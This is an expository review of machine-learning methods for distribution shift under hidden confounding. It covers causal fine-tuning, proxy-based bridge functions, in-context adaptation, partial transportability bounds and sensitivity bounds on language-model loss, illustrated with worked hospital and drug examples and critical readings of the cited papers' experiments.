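Causal Fine-Tuning scored 0.8 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning when the tags were as reliable as in training, and 11.4 points higher when they were mostly misleading. Its own score still fell by more than 41 points between those two conditions, whereas a classifier that ignored the tags would score nearly the same in every column. If we again treat F1 as accuracy, Causal Fine-Tuning was right on about 96% of reviews whose tags matched the text and 44% of the rest, so it still followed the tag more often than not when the two conflicted. The corresponding figures for ordinary fine-tuning were about 98% and 31%.

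Weight averaging, which makes no causal assumptions, achieved most of the same improvement. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods when 70% or 50% of the tags matched. They did not report tests for 30% and 10%, saying the margins were very large. The margins over ordinary fine-tuning are large there, but the margins over weight averaging are only 1.1 and 1.8 points.

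In a second experiment, the tags were meaningless suffixes on "the" and "and". Weight averaging beat Causal Fine-Tuning at every level of shift, on both Yelp and Amazon reviews. With 10% of the suffixes matching on Yelp, ordinary fine-tuning scored 49.24, Causal Fine-Tuning 58.40 and weight averaging 62.92. When Yu and colleagues made the artificial signal four and eight times stronger in the Amazon reviews, Causal Fine-Tuning moved ahead. They take this as a sign that its causal structure matters more as the shift becomes more severe. However, its lead never exceeded 1.3 points, and under the most severe shift, with 10% of the suffixes matching, it shrank from 1.3 points at four times the strength to 0.1 at eight times.

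The most informative test of how the method works uses the tuned copy for both views. Comparing the views then provides no information, and the scores drop to those of ordinary fine-tuning, so the method needs the frozen copy. Shuffling Φ does not help without it, as one would expect if the classifier learns to ignore shuffled features.

The frozen copy may help by keeping the model close to its pretrained state, but that is evidently not enough by itself. Another method in the same experiment also keeps the model close to that state, by averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, and it scored only 31.83 at the 10% level.

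The other two variants are harder to interpret. When Φ is not shuffled, the score at the 10% level is 15.05, and Yu and colleagues cite the gap between this and 49.22 as evidence for predicting under do(x). However, leaving Φ out gives 42.25, so most of the gap comes from the harm Φ does when the classifier can use it. The remaining seven points may come from the shuffled features, perhaps because they act as random noise that makes the classifier less sensitive to small differences. At the three levels with reported tests, the full method and the version with only C did not differ significantly.

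### How far the assumptions hold

Yu and colleagues present their diagram as a guide to designing the method, and they do not claim that language works this way or that C is the true cause of the label. This caution is sensible because their results conflict with a central assumption, that the unstable clue is absent from the frozen view. A linear classifier on the frozen copy of BERT relied on little more than the tag, so the tag must be easy to read from r₀. If both views contain the tag, making them agree does not remove it from C. This may be why the final model still follows the tag so often.

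It is also a strong assumption that the hidden variable can affect the stable part of the input only through low-level features. In pathology, a hospital's dyes and scanner leave traces in its images, and these might count as low-level features. But hospitals also treat different patients, so the tissue itself differs. A method that separates superficial features from meaningful ones would correct at most for the differences in dyes and scanners.

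The artificial tags make the experiments easy to control, but the experiments test only part of the argument. The researchers chose each tag according to the label, so the label influenced the text, which their diagram rules out. They say they did this deliberately, to avoid testing the method on data built to suit it.

The words of a review are much better evidence than the tag, so P(Y|X) and P(Y|do(x)) are almost the same for a model that uses the words well. The experiments therefore show that the method can steer a model towards better evidence when training data are limited. They do not test the harder case, in which the input contains no better evidence and the two quantities differ substantially, as in the hospital example.

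All of these experiments used BERT, a small model by current standards. Yu and colleagues did not test whether larger models, which may need fewer examples to learn to use the words, would benefit as much. The method does not depend on one particular layer. Taking Φ from four other layers gave scores of 44 to 48 at the 10% level, compared with 49 for the original choice and 38 for ordinary fine-tuning.

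*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents GRASP, a method for language models that also requires no labels for the spurious factor. GRASP alters the gradients during fine-tuning to prevent the model from developing a new reliance on the factor. It does not try to remove the factor from the model, because the factor may have legitimate uses. The paper proves that errors in identifying the factor shrink as the spurious correlation becomes stronger, so a weak correlation is harder to find.

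## Inferring the hidden variable from proxies

The interventional rule ignores what an input reveals about the hidden variable. A developer can instead use that evidence and adjust it for the target. If the only change is in how common each value of U is, Bayes' rule gives the adjustment:

P*(u|x) ∝ P(u|x) × P*(u)/P(u).

This is the earlier correction for label shift, with U in place of the label. The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling. The new prediction averages P(y|x,u) over the values of U, weighted by P*(u|x).

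In the hospital example, a marked scan from the source has a 0.9 chance of coming from a specialist centre and a 0.1 chance of coming from a general hospital. In Case A, the share of scans from specialist centres falls from 50% to 10%, so their weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the weight for general hospitals is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Multiplying the chances by these weights gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, which rescale to 0.5 each. The chance of disease for a marked scan is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. The same steps give 21% for unmarked scans, and both results are correct.

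The developer can find the weights without labelled target data. If a share q of the target's scans comes from specialist centres, the mark appears on 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) of all scans. The developer sees it on 18% of them, so q is 10%.

This calculation is easy if the source data include the type of hospital. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* that a developer may well have a record of U for training but not afterwards, for example when U is a sensitive demographic category. If nobody recorded U, the developer needs a proxy, a recorded variable that carries noisy information about U.

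### Recovering the hidden variable from its traces

Suppose every source scan has a billing code, which is "specialist" for 70% of scans from specialist centres and 30% of scans from general hospitals. The developer doesn't know these percentages or which type of hospital each scan came from. Within each type of hospital, the code, the mark and the disease are unrelated to one another, so any association between them in the pooled data must come from the hospital type.

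That is enough to work out the disease rate at each type. Write y for disease, x for the mark and w for the code "specialist", and look for a number r that satisfies

[P(y) − r] × [P(y,x,w) − r P(x,w)] = [P(y,x) − r P(x)] × [P(y,w) − r P(w)].

Each type of hospital contributes to every bracket in proportion to its own disease rate minus r. If r equals the rate at one type, only the other type contributes. Within that type the mark and the code are independent, so the two sides are equal. With the shares that the source data would contain, the equation becomes r² − r + 0.16 = 0, whose solutions, 0.8 and 0.2, are the true disease rates. Since 74% of marked scans show disease, 90% of them must come from the type with the higher rate. The developer still doesn't know which type is the specialist one, but a sum over both types is the same either way.

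Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use a general form of this calculation, adapted from Kuroki and Pearl's work on causal effects. The calculation requires the input and the label to be unrelated once U is known, which is true of the scanner mark but not of most inputs. The method therefore also requires a concept variable, C, through which the input has its whole effect on the label. In the paper's medical example, X is the raw health record, with temperatures and blood cultures, C is a physician's summary of whether an infection is present and how far it has spread, and Y is the diagnosis. U might be the patient's income, and the proxy the region where the patient lives. The source data must contain X, C, Y and the proxy, but the target data need only contain unlabelled inputs.

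For inputs with many features, they replace the equations with an autoencoder, a network that compresses the recorded variables into a guess at U and then reconstructs them. They allow each variable to be reconstructed only from its causes in the diagram. They tested this on 10,000 simulated examples in which one of two hidden groups made up 10% of the source and 90% of the target:

| Method | AUC in source | AUC in target |
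|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 0.956 | 0.686 |
| Reweighting the inputs | 0.911 | 0.327 |
| Correcting for label shift | 0.956 | 0.685 |
| Autoencoder that ignores the diagram | 0.955 | 0.673 |
| Autoencoder that follows the diagram | 0.943 | 0.813 |
| Same correction with U known | 0.784 | 0.917 |
| Training on labelled target data | 0.761 | 0.919 |

When U is known, the correction does almost as well as training on target labels, so the formula works. Inferring U from the proxy recovers a little over half of the loss. The two standard corrections don't help, and reweighting the inputs does much worse than chance. This was a favourable test, though, because Alabdulmohsin and colleagues chose a simulation in which direct transfer fails and the ideal correction succeeds. The proxy in the table is the noisiest of the three they tried, and with it, a version that solved the equations directly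 did worse than direct transfer.

### Correcting the prediction without recovering U

Recovering U is harder than the task requires, since the developer only wants the right prediction. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, go straight to the prediction with a bridge function, h. It assigns a number to each value of the proxy so that the average of these numbers gives the right chance of the label:

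P(y|x) = Σ_w h(w) P(w|x).

In the source, 66% of marked scans and 34% of unmarked scans have the code "specialist". The developer therefore has two equations:

0.66 h(specialist) + 0.34 h(general) = 0.74

0.34 h(specialist) + 0.66 h(general) = 0.26

The solution is h(specialist) = 1.25 and h(general) = −0.25. These values fall outside the range of probabilities, but they average to the correct disease rate at each type of hospital: 0.7 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.8 for specialist centres, and likewise 0.2 for general hospitals. They therefore give the right answer for any mix of the two. In Case A, half of the marked scans have the code "specialist", so the prediction is 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.50. The developer does not need to estimate anything about U, but the target data must include the code as well as the scans.

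If the mark itself affected the diagnosis, h would need separate values for marked and unmarked scans. That would make four unknowns, but one source supplies only two equations. Tsai and colleagues give two solutions. The first uses a concept variable that is also recorded in the target. The second uses several source domains with different mixes of U, each of which adds its own equations. There must be at least as many domains as values of U. When the variables are continuous, kernel methods, which compare each example with all the others, estimate h and the proxy's distribution in two successive regressions.

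The same bridge can give the interventional quantity that the developer lacked in Case A. The code is "specialist" for 34% of all the scans there, so the new value of P(disease|do(mark)) is 0.34 × 1.25 − 0.66 × 0.25 = 0.26. Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* that, if the source domains vary enough, finding this quantity requires observing only the proxy in the target.

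On the simulated task of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, the AUC of the concept version stayed nearly constant as the hidden group's share rose from 10% to 90%. This version used the concept and the proxy from the target, which the earlier methods did not, although adding the target's proxy to one of them made no difference. Tsai and colleagues then tested the multi-domain version on three variants of the task, each with three sources. Its AUC was 0.885, 0.932 and 0.857, compared with 0.803, 0.894 and 0.848 for ordinary training on the pooled sources. Training on target labels gave 0.943, 0.943 and 0.888.

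They also tested both versions on real chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection. The task was to predict whether a patient's radiology report contained no findings, and they resampled the data to change how this label was related to the patient's sex. Age served as the proxy. When the concept was the report's text, adaptation recovered much of the lost performance. However, the labels came from the same reports, so a developer who had reports for the target's patients could read the labels off them. The version with several domains, which doesn't use the reports, barely improved on ordinary training with the pooled sources. Tsai and colleagues suggest that two source domains may have been too few or too similar. Age may also be a poor proxy, because an X-ray shows signs of a patient's age whatever the value of U.

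### One proxy and some revealing inputs

Prashant and colleagues' method works with either one proxy in the source or several source datasets, only one of which needs labels. With several datasets, the identity of the dataset serves as the proxy. The method needs neither a concept nor a proxy in the target.

A single proxy normally leaves the answer open. In the hospital example, the mark and the code agree in 66% of scans. This could be because 90% of marked scans come from specialist centres and the code is right 70% of the time, as is in fact the case. But it could equally be because the mark identifies the hospital perfectly and the code is right 66% of the time. Prashant and colleagues settle the matter with two conditions:

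- **Rank.** The table of P(w|u), with one row for each value of U, must have full rank. No row may be a weighted sum of the others, so the proxy must have at least as many values as U.
- **Weak overlap.** For each value of U, some input must make that value at least η likely, where η is greater than one half.

They prove that any two explanations that meet these conditions and fit the data agree about P(u|x), apart from the names of the values, to within a constant multiple of

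(1 − η)/(2η − 1).

This expression is about 0.01 for η = 0.99, 0.125 for η = 0.9, and 2 for η = 0.6. A bound of 2 is no restriction, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The method therefore depends on the inputs being rich enough to reveal U.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Train an encoder that turns each input into probabilities for the values of U, together with a table of P(w|u), so that the two jointly predict the proxy. Increase the number of values until the predictions stop improving.
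2. Among the solutions that fit, favour the one whose table has the most even rows. A penalty on the largest variance within a row does this. It amounts to assuming that some inputs reveal U completely.
3. Train a mixture of experts, which is a network with a separate final layer for each value of U. Weight the experts' predictions by the encoder's probabilities.
4. In the target, estimate P*(u)/P(u) from unlabelled inputs, and reweight the encoder's probabilities by the formula at the start of this section. The experts stay as they are.

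With the single scanner mark, the second step would wrongly treat the mark as a perfect sign of a specialist centre, and the experts would learn disease rates of 74% and 26%. In Case A, the method would estimate that 18% of the scans come from specialist centres, but it would still give each marked scan a 74% chance of disease, as direct transfer does. With the five marks of the earlier example, the correction would work because some scans identify the hospital almost with certainty.

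On simulated data with three hidden groups, the method's accuracy in the target was 89.6% with a proxy and 81.1% with several datasets, compared with 48.4% and 46.6% for ordinary training. Without the penalty, its accuracy was 87.0% and 79.4%, so most of the gain came from the other steps.

Prashant and colleagues also used five prediction tasks from United States census data. In the first three tasks below, the hidden group made up 5% of the source and 95% of the target. In the last two, most source records came from California and most target records from Puerto Rico. The table gives accuracy in the target.

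| Task | Hidden variable | Information about it | Ordinary training | Best rival method | Prashant et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | Public insurance, living independently | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| Public health insurance | Age | Artificial proxy, 80% accurate | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Commute over 20 minutes | State | Artificial proxy, 95% accurate | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |
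| Income | State | Three datasets | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Same address a year ago | State | Three datasets | 75.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |

The largest gain over ordinary training was on the commuting task, where the proxy was almost a record of the hidden variable. Employment is the only task with naturally occurring proxies, and there the lead over the best rival is within the variation between runs, although the lead in AUC is clearer (0.718 against 0.671). Among the rivals, invariant risk minimisation, the variance penalty and worst-group training all did worse even though they received the true hidden variable during training. This is expected, because they produce a single rule for every mix of groups.

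The comparison with Tsai and colleagues' method is less fair. That method needs both a proxy and several domains, so Prashant and colleagues gave it random noise in place of whichever was missing. They also cut its training data to 5,000 examples because its memory use grows with dataset size.

*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* compares the two methods independently. In one of its simulations, U can take any value between 0 and 1, and the proxy gives only a rough range for it. Both methods did worse than ordinary training with a few target labels, whatever the size of the shift. For the largest shift, the mean squared error was 0.47 for Prashant and colleagues' method, 0.41 for Tsai and colleagues' and 0.28 for ordinary training. But the input in this simulation is unrelated to U, so U is not a confounder. The weak-overlap condition also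 fails by design, because no input can reveal U. Tsai and colleagues' method did beat ordinary training on images of rotated shapes and on partly simulated census data.

### Unlabelled inputs as a proxy

A collection of target inputs gives evidence about the target's mix of hidden values, as the 18% of marked scans did in Case A. A model can learn to use this evidence without an explicit formula. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of inputs, with each sequence drawn from a single environment. The model predicts each input's label after reading the earlier inputs in the sequence, but not their labels. After training, it reads the target's inputs as they arrive.

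If the training regions had different mixes of hospitals, such a model could learn that a marked scan is a weaker sign of disease where marks are rare. This is the reweighting formula in another form. It also resembles the earlier regression example, in which the average input in an environment revealed the value of U.

Gupta and colleagues prove that without context the model behaves like one trained in the ordinary way on the pooled data. As the context from a training environment grows, its loss approaches that of a model that is given the environment. For new environments, they study a simple case with two classes, each forming a bell-shaped cluster of inputs. Unlabelled inputs can show where the clusters are but not which class each one belongs to. Their guarantee therefore covers a new environment only if that environment is closer to some training environment than to any training environment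 with its two classes swapped.

The method was tested on four image datasets. The table gives average accuracy in new environments. For the last column, the training sequences contained a mix of inputs from all the environments, so that the context gave no information about any particular one.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | No context | 25 inputs | 100 inputs | 100 inputs, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
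| Handwriting, new writers | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Digits, new rotations | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Tumour slides, new hospital | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Photographs, new corruptions | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

The handwriting results fit the theory well. The gain appears only with context, and most of it disappears when the training sequences mix different writers. Accuracy on the hardest writer also rose, from 59.0% with ordinary training to 70.6%. The larger gain on tumour slides has a different cause, since it appeared even without context and did not depend on grouping the training slides by hospital. That gain is therefore not evidence that the model inferred anything about the new hospital from its slides. Gupta and colleagues think that training on sequences taught the network better features.

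Later methods differ in what they take from the context. Yan and Guo (2025), in *Context-Aware Self-Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, average the features of a batch of inputs and use the result to adjust the model. Delanois, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Context is All You Need*, adapt a network while it is in use by scaling and shifting its internal features, and report consistent gains for both classifiers and language models. *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers* (2026) studies prompts that contain both labelled and unlabelled examples. A few labels would establish which cluster is which.

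### When the correction fails

Most of these methods assume that U has only a few values. The hospital label in pathology stands for several causes, and each combination of them could count as a separate value of U. If U is continuous, no finite number of source domains is enough in general. Tsai and colleagues construct a case in which a bridge function fits every source domain perfectly and fails in the next domain. They expect the error to shrink with more source domains if the label depends smoothly on U. Their method also worked in simulations with a continuous U and only two source domains.

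A proxy can also be too coarse. Suppose cancer centres and heart centres share a billing code, and the disease is much more common at cancer centres. A change in the balance between the two would not show up in the codes. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* groups together the values of the hidden variable that the proxy cannot separate. It proves that the right predictor can still be found if the source domains mix the groups in sufficiently different ways, but not if values within a group differ in ways that matter for the label.

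The target must also contain no new value of U. Suppose all its scans come from screening clinics, a type absent from the source, where 18% of scans have the mark. The inputs look exactly like those in Case A, so the formula gives marked scans a 50% chance of disease, even though only 1% of the clinics' patients have it. The developer can sometimes detect a new value of U from the inputs. If only 5% of scans had the mark, the estimated share of specialist centres would be −6%, so no mix of the known hospital types could have produced the data.

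The formula fails in Case B because the link from U to X has changed. Half of the scans have the mark, as in the source, so both weights are 1 and the prediction for a marked scan stays at 74% instead of falling to 26%. The correction can also make predictions worse. If the hospitals swap scanners and specialist centres also become rare, as in Case A, 82% of the scans have the mark. The formula then estimates that specialist centres make up 90% of the target, when they make up 10%. It raises the prediction for marked scans from 74% to 79%, while the true figure is 21%.

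A proxy recorded in the target can solve this problem. In Case B, the code is "specialist" for 34% of marked scans, and the bridge function turns this into 0.34 × 1.25 − 0.66 × 0.25 = 0.26, the correct answer. Tsai and colleagues' assumptions formally exclude Case B, but their calculation requires only that the links from U to the proxy and from U and X to the label stay the same. It does not use the source's link between U and X. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues explicitly allow the domain to affect the input directly.

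The prediction then depends heavily on the proxy. If clerks in the target assign the right code 60% of the time instead of 70%, the bridge function gives unmarked scans in Case A a 35% chance of disease. The true figure is 21%, and direct transfer would have given 26%. Weak proxies also magnify sampling error. An error of 5 percentage points in the share of "specialist" codes shifts the prediction by 7.5 points if the code is right 70% of the time, and by 30 points if it is right 55% of the time.

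## Bounding the loss when the hidden variable cannot be recovered

Without a usable proxy, a developer cannot work out the right prediction for the target, but may still be able to bound the error of the current one. Statisticians call this partial identification. The data and assumptions give a range that must contain the true value, such as the earlier range of 37% to 87% for the disease rate if every scan had the mark.

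Suppose the developer in the hospital example doesn't know how many types of hospital there are or what will change in the target. But doctors are sure that every type has a disease rate between 20% and 80%, and that the mark has no effect on the disease. The rule that predicts disease from the mark must then be wrong for 20% to 80% of the target's scans, regardless of the mix of hospitals and which scanners they use. Its error rates in Case A (26%) and Case B (74%) both fall in this range.

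More source data would not narrow the range. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) contrasts such a range with a confidence interval, which shrinks as the sample grows. Narrowing the range requires further knowledge, and *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of bound by the knowledge they use. Worst-case bounds use little beyond the data. Instrumental-variable bounds also use a recorded variable that affects the input and can affect the label only through the input. Sensitivity bounds assume a maximum strength for the hidden variable, as the doctors' limits do.

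### Partial transportability

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim apply this idea to target loss. They call a quantity, such as a classifier's error, partially transportable if the source data and the causal diagram imply an upper limit that holds in every target consistent with them. A limit of 100% on an error rate is always true but uninformative, so they look for the lowest limit that the data and diagram support.

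The paper's two-variable example has an input X, a label Y and a hidden common cause. Suppose X is 1 if a patient takes a drug, Y is 1 if the patient still has symptoms, and the data come from two source hospitals. The target hospital has the same mix of patients as Source 1, and the drug has the same effect there, but the target's doctors prescribe like those in Source 2. The rule predicts symptoms for patients who do not take the drug and no symptoms for those who do. The table shows the share of patients in each group for both sources and two possible targets, calculated from the probabilities in the paper.

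| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Harmless target | Harmful target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug, no symptoms | 4.75% | 0.5% | 4.75% | 77% |
| No drug, symptoms | 18.25% | 85.5% | 81.25% | 9% |
| Drug, no symptoms | 72.25% | 9.0% | 9.25% | 0% |
| Drug, symptoms | 4.75% | 5.0% | 4.75% | 14% |
| Error of the rule | 9.5% | 5.5% | 9.5% | 91% |

(Jalaldoust and colleagues give the source errors as about 11% and 6%.)

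Both targets fit everything the developer knows, because two explanations fit Source 1. In one, the drug works for 90.5% of patients, whose symptoms clear up if they take it and persist if they don't. The other 9.5% respond the opposite way. The rule then has an error of 9.5% wherever patients respond in these proportions. In the other explanation, the drug does nothing. Symptoms persist in 23% of patients and clear up in 77%, and the doctors in Source 1 prescribe mostly to patients who will get well anyway. If the target's doctors prescribe to 14% of patients, all of whom will stay ill, the rule is wrong for 91% of patients, made up of those 14% and the 77% who get well without the drug.

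### Turning equal mechanisms into constraints

To find the worst target systematically, Jalaldoust and colleagues use a method that goes back to Balke and Pearl's work on clinical trials. However complicated the hidden causes are, there are only four kinds of patient: those who always have symptoms, those who never do, those who have them only on the drug, and those who have them only off it. Each patient either takes the drug or does not, which makes eight groups. A causal model of a hospital then reduces to the share of patients in each group, with the eight shares adding up to 100%.

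The developer's knowledge becomes a set of equations:

- The shares in each source must reproduce the data from that source.
- The four kinds of patient must be as common in the target as in Source 1, because the label arises in the same way in both.
- The drug must be as common in the target as in Source 2, because the input arises in the same way in both.

The task is to find the shares that maximize the rule's error while satisfying these equations. The equations and the error are both linear in the shares, so standard software can solve the problem exactly.

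The answer can also be worked out by hand. In Source 1, 4.75% of patients were well without the drug, and the 77% who took it might all have been well without it too. Therefore, at most 81.75% of the target's patients can be off the drug and well. At most 14% can be on the drug and ill. Both limits can be reached at once, so the highest possible error is their sum, 95.75%.

This is almost no guarantee. The other three rules that use only the drug (always predict symptoms, never predict them, or predict them for patients on the drug) can also be wrong at least 95% of the time, so a coin toss has a better guarantee than any of them. The equations fix how common each kind of patient is and how common the drug is, but they leave open who gets the drug, which is what the hidden common cause influences.

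Jalaldoust and colleagues report a much lower worst-case error of 18% and conclude that the rule performs well even in the worst case. The harmful target in the table satisfies their stated constraints, so their search must have missed it. They searched with neural networks, which they need for larger problems because the number of groups grows extremely fast. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways a yes-or-no label could respond. The networks for source and target share their weights wherever the mechanisms are the same, and training adjusts the target's remaining weights to maximise the error. If training stops too early, the reported bound is too low and the rule looks safer than it is.

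### When the bound is informative

The method gives a useful bound when the diagram confines the change to a small part of the system. Jalaldoust and colleagues used a version of Colored MNIST in which the label is whether a handwritten digit is five or more. Red matches one label in 90% of the images in one source and 80% in the other, and only the choice of colour may change in the target. With c for the colour, the target distribution is

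P*(x, y) = P(y) Σ_c P*(c|y) P(x|c,y).

The sources supply every factor except P*(c|y), which consists of two unknown numbers, the chance of red for each label. Searching over them gave a worst-case error of about 95% for ordinary training, 90% for worst-group training and 65% for invariant risk minimisation. A classifier given the digits in greyscale had an error of 25% whatever the chances of red were.

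Causal robust optimisation uses the same search to improve a classifier. It finds the worst allowed target for the current classifier, adds examples from that target to a collection, and retrains the classifier to minimise its largest loss over all the targets collected. It repeats these steps until it can find no target that is substantially worse. On the coloured digits, one of the targets it constructed paired green with the label and the next paired red with it. The classifier then had to ignore colour, and its worst-case error fell to about 25%. In the earlier example with three classifiers, the procedure chose the rule based on the label's effect.

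Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with standard training is unequal, because only their method receives a causal diagram. They also accept that such diagrams are hard to draw for text and images. In Colored MNIST the researchers added the colour themselves, so they knew what could change. A developer with real scans would have to know that the scanner affects only certain features, and that no other mechanism differs.

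### Transfer can fail even when the causal functions are shared

An appendix on hidden confounders in *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) returns to the drug example, using the harmless target in the table. The function that produces the label and the hidden variables that feed into it are the same in this target as in Source 1, but 34% of the patients on the drug have symptoms, compared with 6% in Source 1. Without a common cause, this would be covariate shift, and the learned probabilities would still be right.

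The probabilities change because different patients take the drug. In Source 1, 77% of patients take it, and it works for nearly all of them. In the target, only 14% take it, and it has the opposite effect on a third of them. The rule's error stays at 9.5% because the rule is wrong only for patients who respond in the opposite way, and they are as common in the target as in Source 1. Direct transfer would therefore have given the right yes-or-no predictions as often as before, but its probabilities for treated patients would have been badly wrong. The developer could not have known in advance that the error rate would stay the same in this target.

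Jalaldoust and Bareinboim propose using the range of possible targets in two ways. With no target data, the developer can choose the prediction whose worst loss over that range is smallest. With a few labelled target examples, the developer can fit a model to them but allow only models within the range. In their simulation, this restriction helped when there were few target examples, but the advantage disappeared as the number grew. The reason it helped is unclear, since the constraints in this example rule out almost nothing.

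If the true target lies inside the range and not on its edge, the advantage disappears once there are enough labelled examples to locate the target more precisely than the range does. A small sample can be enough. In the hospital example, the doctors' limits place the rule's error between 20% and 80%, a range of 60 percentage points. A random sample of 25 labelled target scans estimates that error to within about 20 points either way, a range of only about 40.

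Source data are much more useful when the mechanism is shared and there is no confounder, because they then determine the right prediction itself. A small target sample cannot replace a very large source sample in that case. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show that, without confounding, the developer does not need to know whether the mechanism is shared. The developer can train one model on the pooled data and another on the target data alone, then choose between them using held-out target examples. The extra loss from this choice is at most of order 1/√n for n target examples.

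### Short and long models of text

Causal diagrams are hardest to draw for language, where the omitted information may be anything from the writer's age to a detail that the model's representation has lost. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael do without a detailed diagram and ask only how strong the omitted information is. In their setting, a developer has labelled source texts and unlabelled target texts, and wants to estimate the model's average loss on the target.

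The standard estimate has two ingredients. One is a model g that predicts the loss on each text. The other is a set of weights α, which measure how much more common each kind of text is in the target than in the source. The estimate is

E_P*[g] + E_P[α(ℓ − g)],

where ℓ is the actual loss. The first term is the predicted loss on the target texts, and the second corrects it using the prediction errors on source texts, weighted to resemble the target. This estimate is called doubly robust because it is right if either g or α is right.

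In practice, both can use only h(X), the model's representation of the text. Lin and colleagues call these the short models. The long models would also use the full text and the unrecorded variables U. If the long models are necessary for a correct estimate, using the short ones causes omitted variable bias. Lin and colleagues extend an earlier result on causal effects to show that

|short estimate − true target loss| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

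In the hospital example, the representation is the scanner mark, the omitted variable is the type of hospital, and the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. In Case B, where the hospitals have swapped scanners, half the scans in both the source and the target have the mark, so the short weights are all 1. The short estimate of the target error is therefore 26%, the same as the source error, but the true target error is 74%.

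| Term | Meaning | Value in Case B |
|---|---|---|
| σ, fidelity | Typical error of the short model when it predicts the loss | 0.44 |
| ν, overlap | Typical size of the short weights, which is 1 if the representation is equally distributed in source and target | 1 |
| C_Y | How much of the short model's error in predicting the loss the omitted information would explain | 0.41 |
| C_D | How much the omitted information would add to the size of the weights | 2.67 |
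| ρ | Correlation between the changes that the omitted information would make to g and to α | 1 |

C_Y² is the fraction of the short model's squared error that the long model would remove. C_D² is the proportional increase in the average squared weight. It is large here because unmarked scans from specialist centres rise from 5% of all scans to 45%, which gives them a long weight of 9, while marked ones fall from 45% to 5% and get a weight of 1/9. The product of the five terms is 0.48, exactly the gap between 26% and 74%. (Lin and colleagues define ρ as the square of the correlation, but the inequality needs the correlation itself.)

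A developer can estimate σ and ν from the data. The other three, the sensitivity parameters, depend on the omitted information, so the developer has to assume values for them. The bound uses only their product. In the hospital example, the worst-case error is 26% plus 44 percentage points times this product. The true product is about 1.09. A developer who assumed 0.5 would calculate a worst case of 48%, far below the true error.

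To make the choice less arbitrary, Lin and colleagues suggest benchmarking. The developer treats a richer representation as the long model, compares it with the one in use, and calculates the three parameters from the difference. If there is no richer representation, the developer can treat the current one as the long model and remove features to create a short one. Either way, the benchmark only measures the strength of information the developer has, and information that nobody recorded could be much stronger.

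### Testing the bound on language models

Lin and colleagues tested the bound on GPT-4.1's answers to mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so its scores matter less here than the error in estimating them. The source was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems that the model had probably seen in training. The targets were two sets of altered problems from MATH-Perturb, one with changes to surface details, such as the numbers, and one with changes to the reasoning required.

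The standard estimate was too optimistic for both sets, especially the one with changed reasoning. Since the true performance was known, Lin and colleagues could increase the product of the sensitivity parameters until the bound matched it. They treat this product as a measure of how much each representation omits. For the surface changes, it was similar for every representation, from simple word counts to GPT-4.1's own. For the changes in reasoning, it was much larger, and GPT-4.1's representation omitted the least. Most of the others had overlap values close to 1, which means they hardly distinguished the original problems from the ones that required new reasoning.

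The bound assumes that every combination of text and omitted variable in the target can also occur in the source. Memorisation may violate this assumption. If GPT-4.1 had seen every MATH problem in training and none of the altered ones, the hidden variable would take the value "not seen before" in the target but never in the source. C_D would be infinite, and the bound would guarantee nothing. The fitted product would then only describe the size of the error already observed and would not measure the strength of the omitted variable.

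The bound can also serve as a training objective. The developer minimises the short estimate of the target loss plus the maximum bias, rather than the short estimate alone. Lin and colleagues first tested this on Amazon reviews, training on musical instruments and testing on office products. They generated the labels from ten known features and withheld some from the model, so they could calculate the true sensitivity parameters. The stronger the withheld features were, the more the new objective improved on the standard estimate.

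They then tried 11 values of the product on each of two datasets with real labels. In EmoBank, readers rated how positive a sentence was. The source contained sentences that their writers meant to be positive, and the target contained those meant to be negative. Performance on the target improved as the product rose to about 0.8, then declined. In the other dataset, the task was to recognise hate speech, with Reddit comments as the source and comments from another site, Gab, as the target. There the improvement peaked at only about 0.06.

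Lin and colleagues infer that the omitted information is strong in EmoBank and weak in the hate-speech data, where the Reddit comments came from communities with users similar to Gab's. This is plausible, but the peak only shows which penalty worked best for one simple model, and the penalty may help partly by discouraging overfitting. EmoBank also violates the overlap assumption if the omitted variable is the writer's intention, because the researchers split the sentences by intention.

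### Is worst-case training too cautious?

The decline after each peak supports the main objection to these methods, that preparing for the worst case can make a model perform worse on its actual target. The best value for EmoBank was about 13 times the best value for hate speech, and finding either peak required labelled target data. A developer without such data could easily choose a value much too high or too low. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) lists this reliance on outside inputs, including sensitivity parameters, as a limitation of existing bounds, and derives bounds from the observed data instead.

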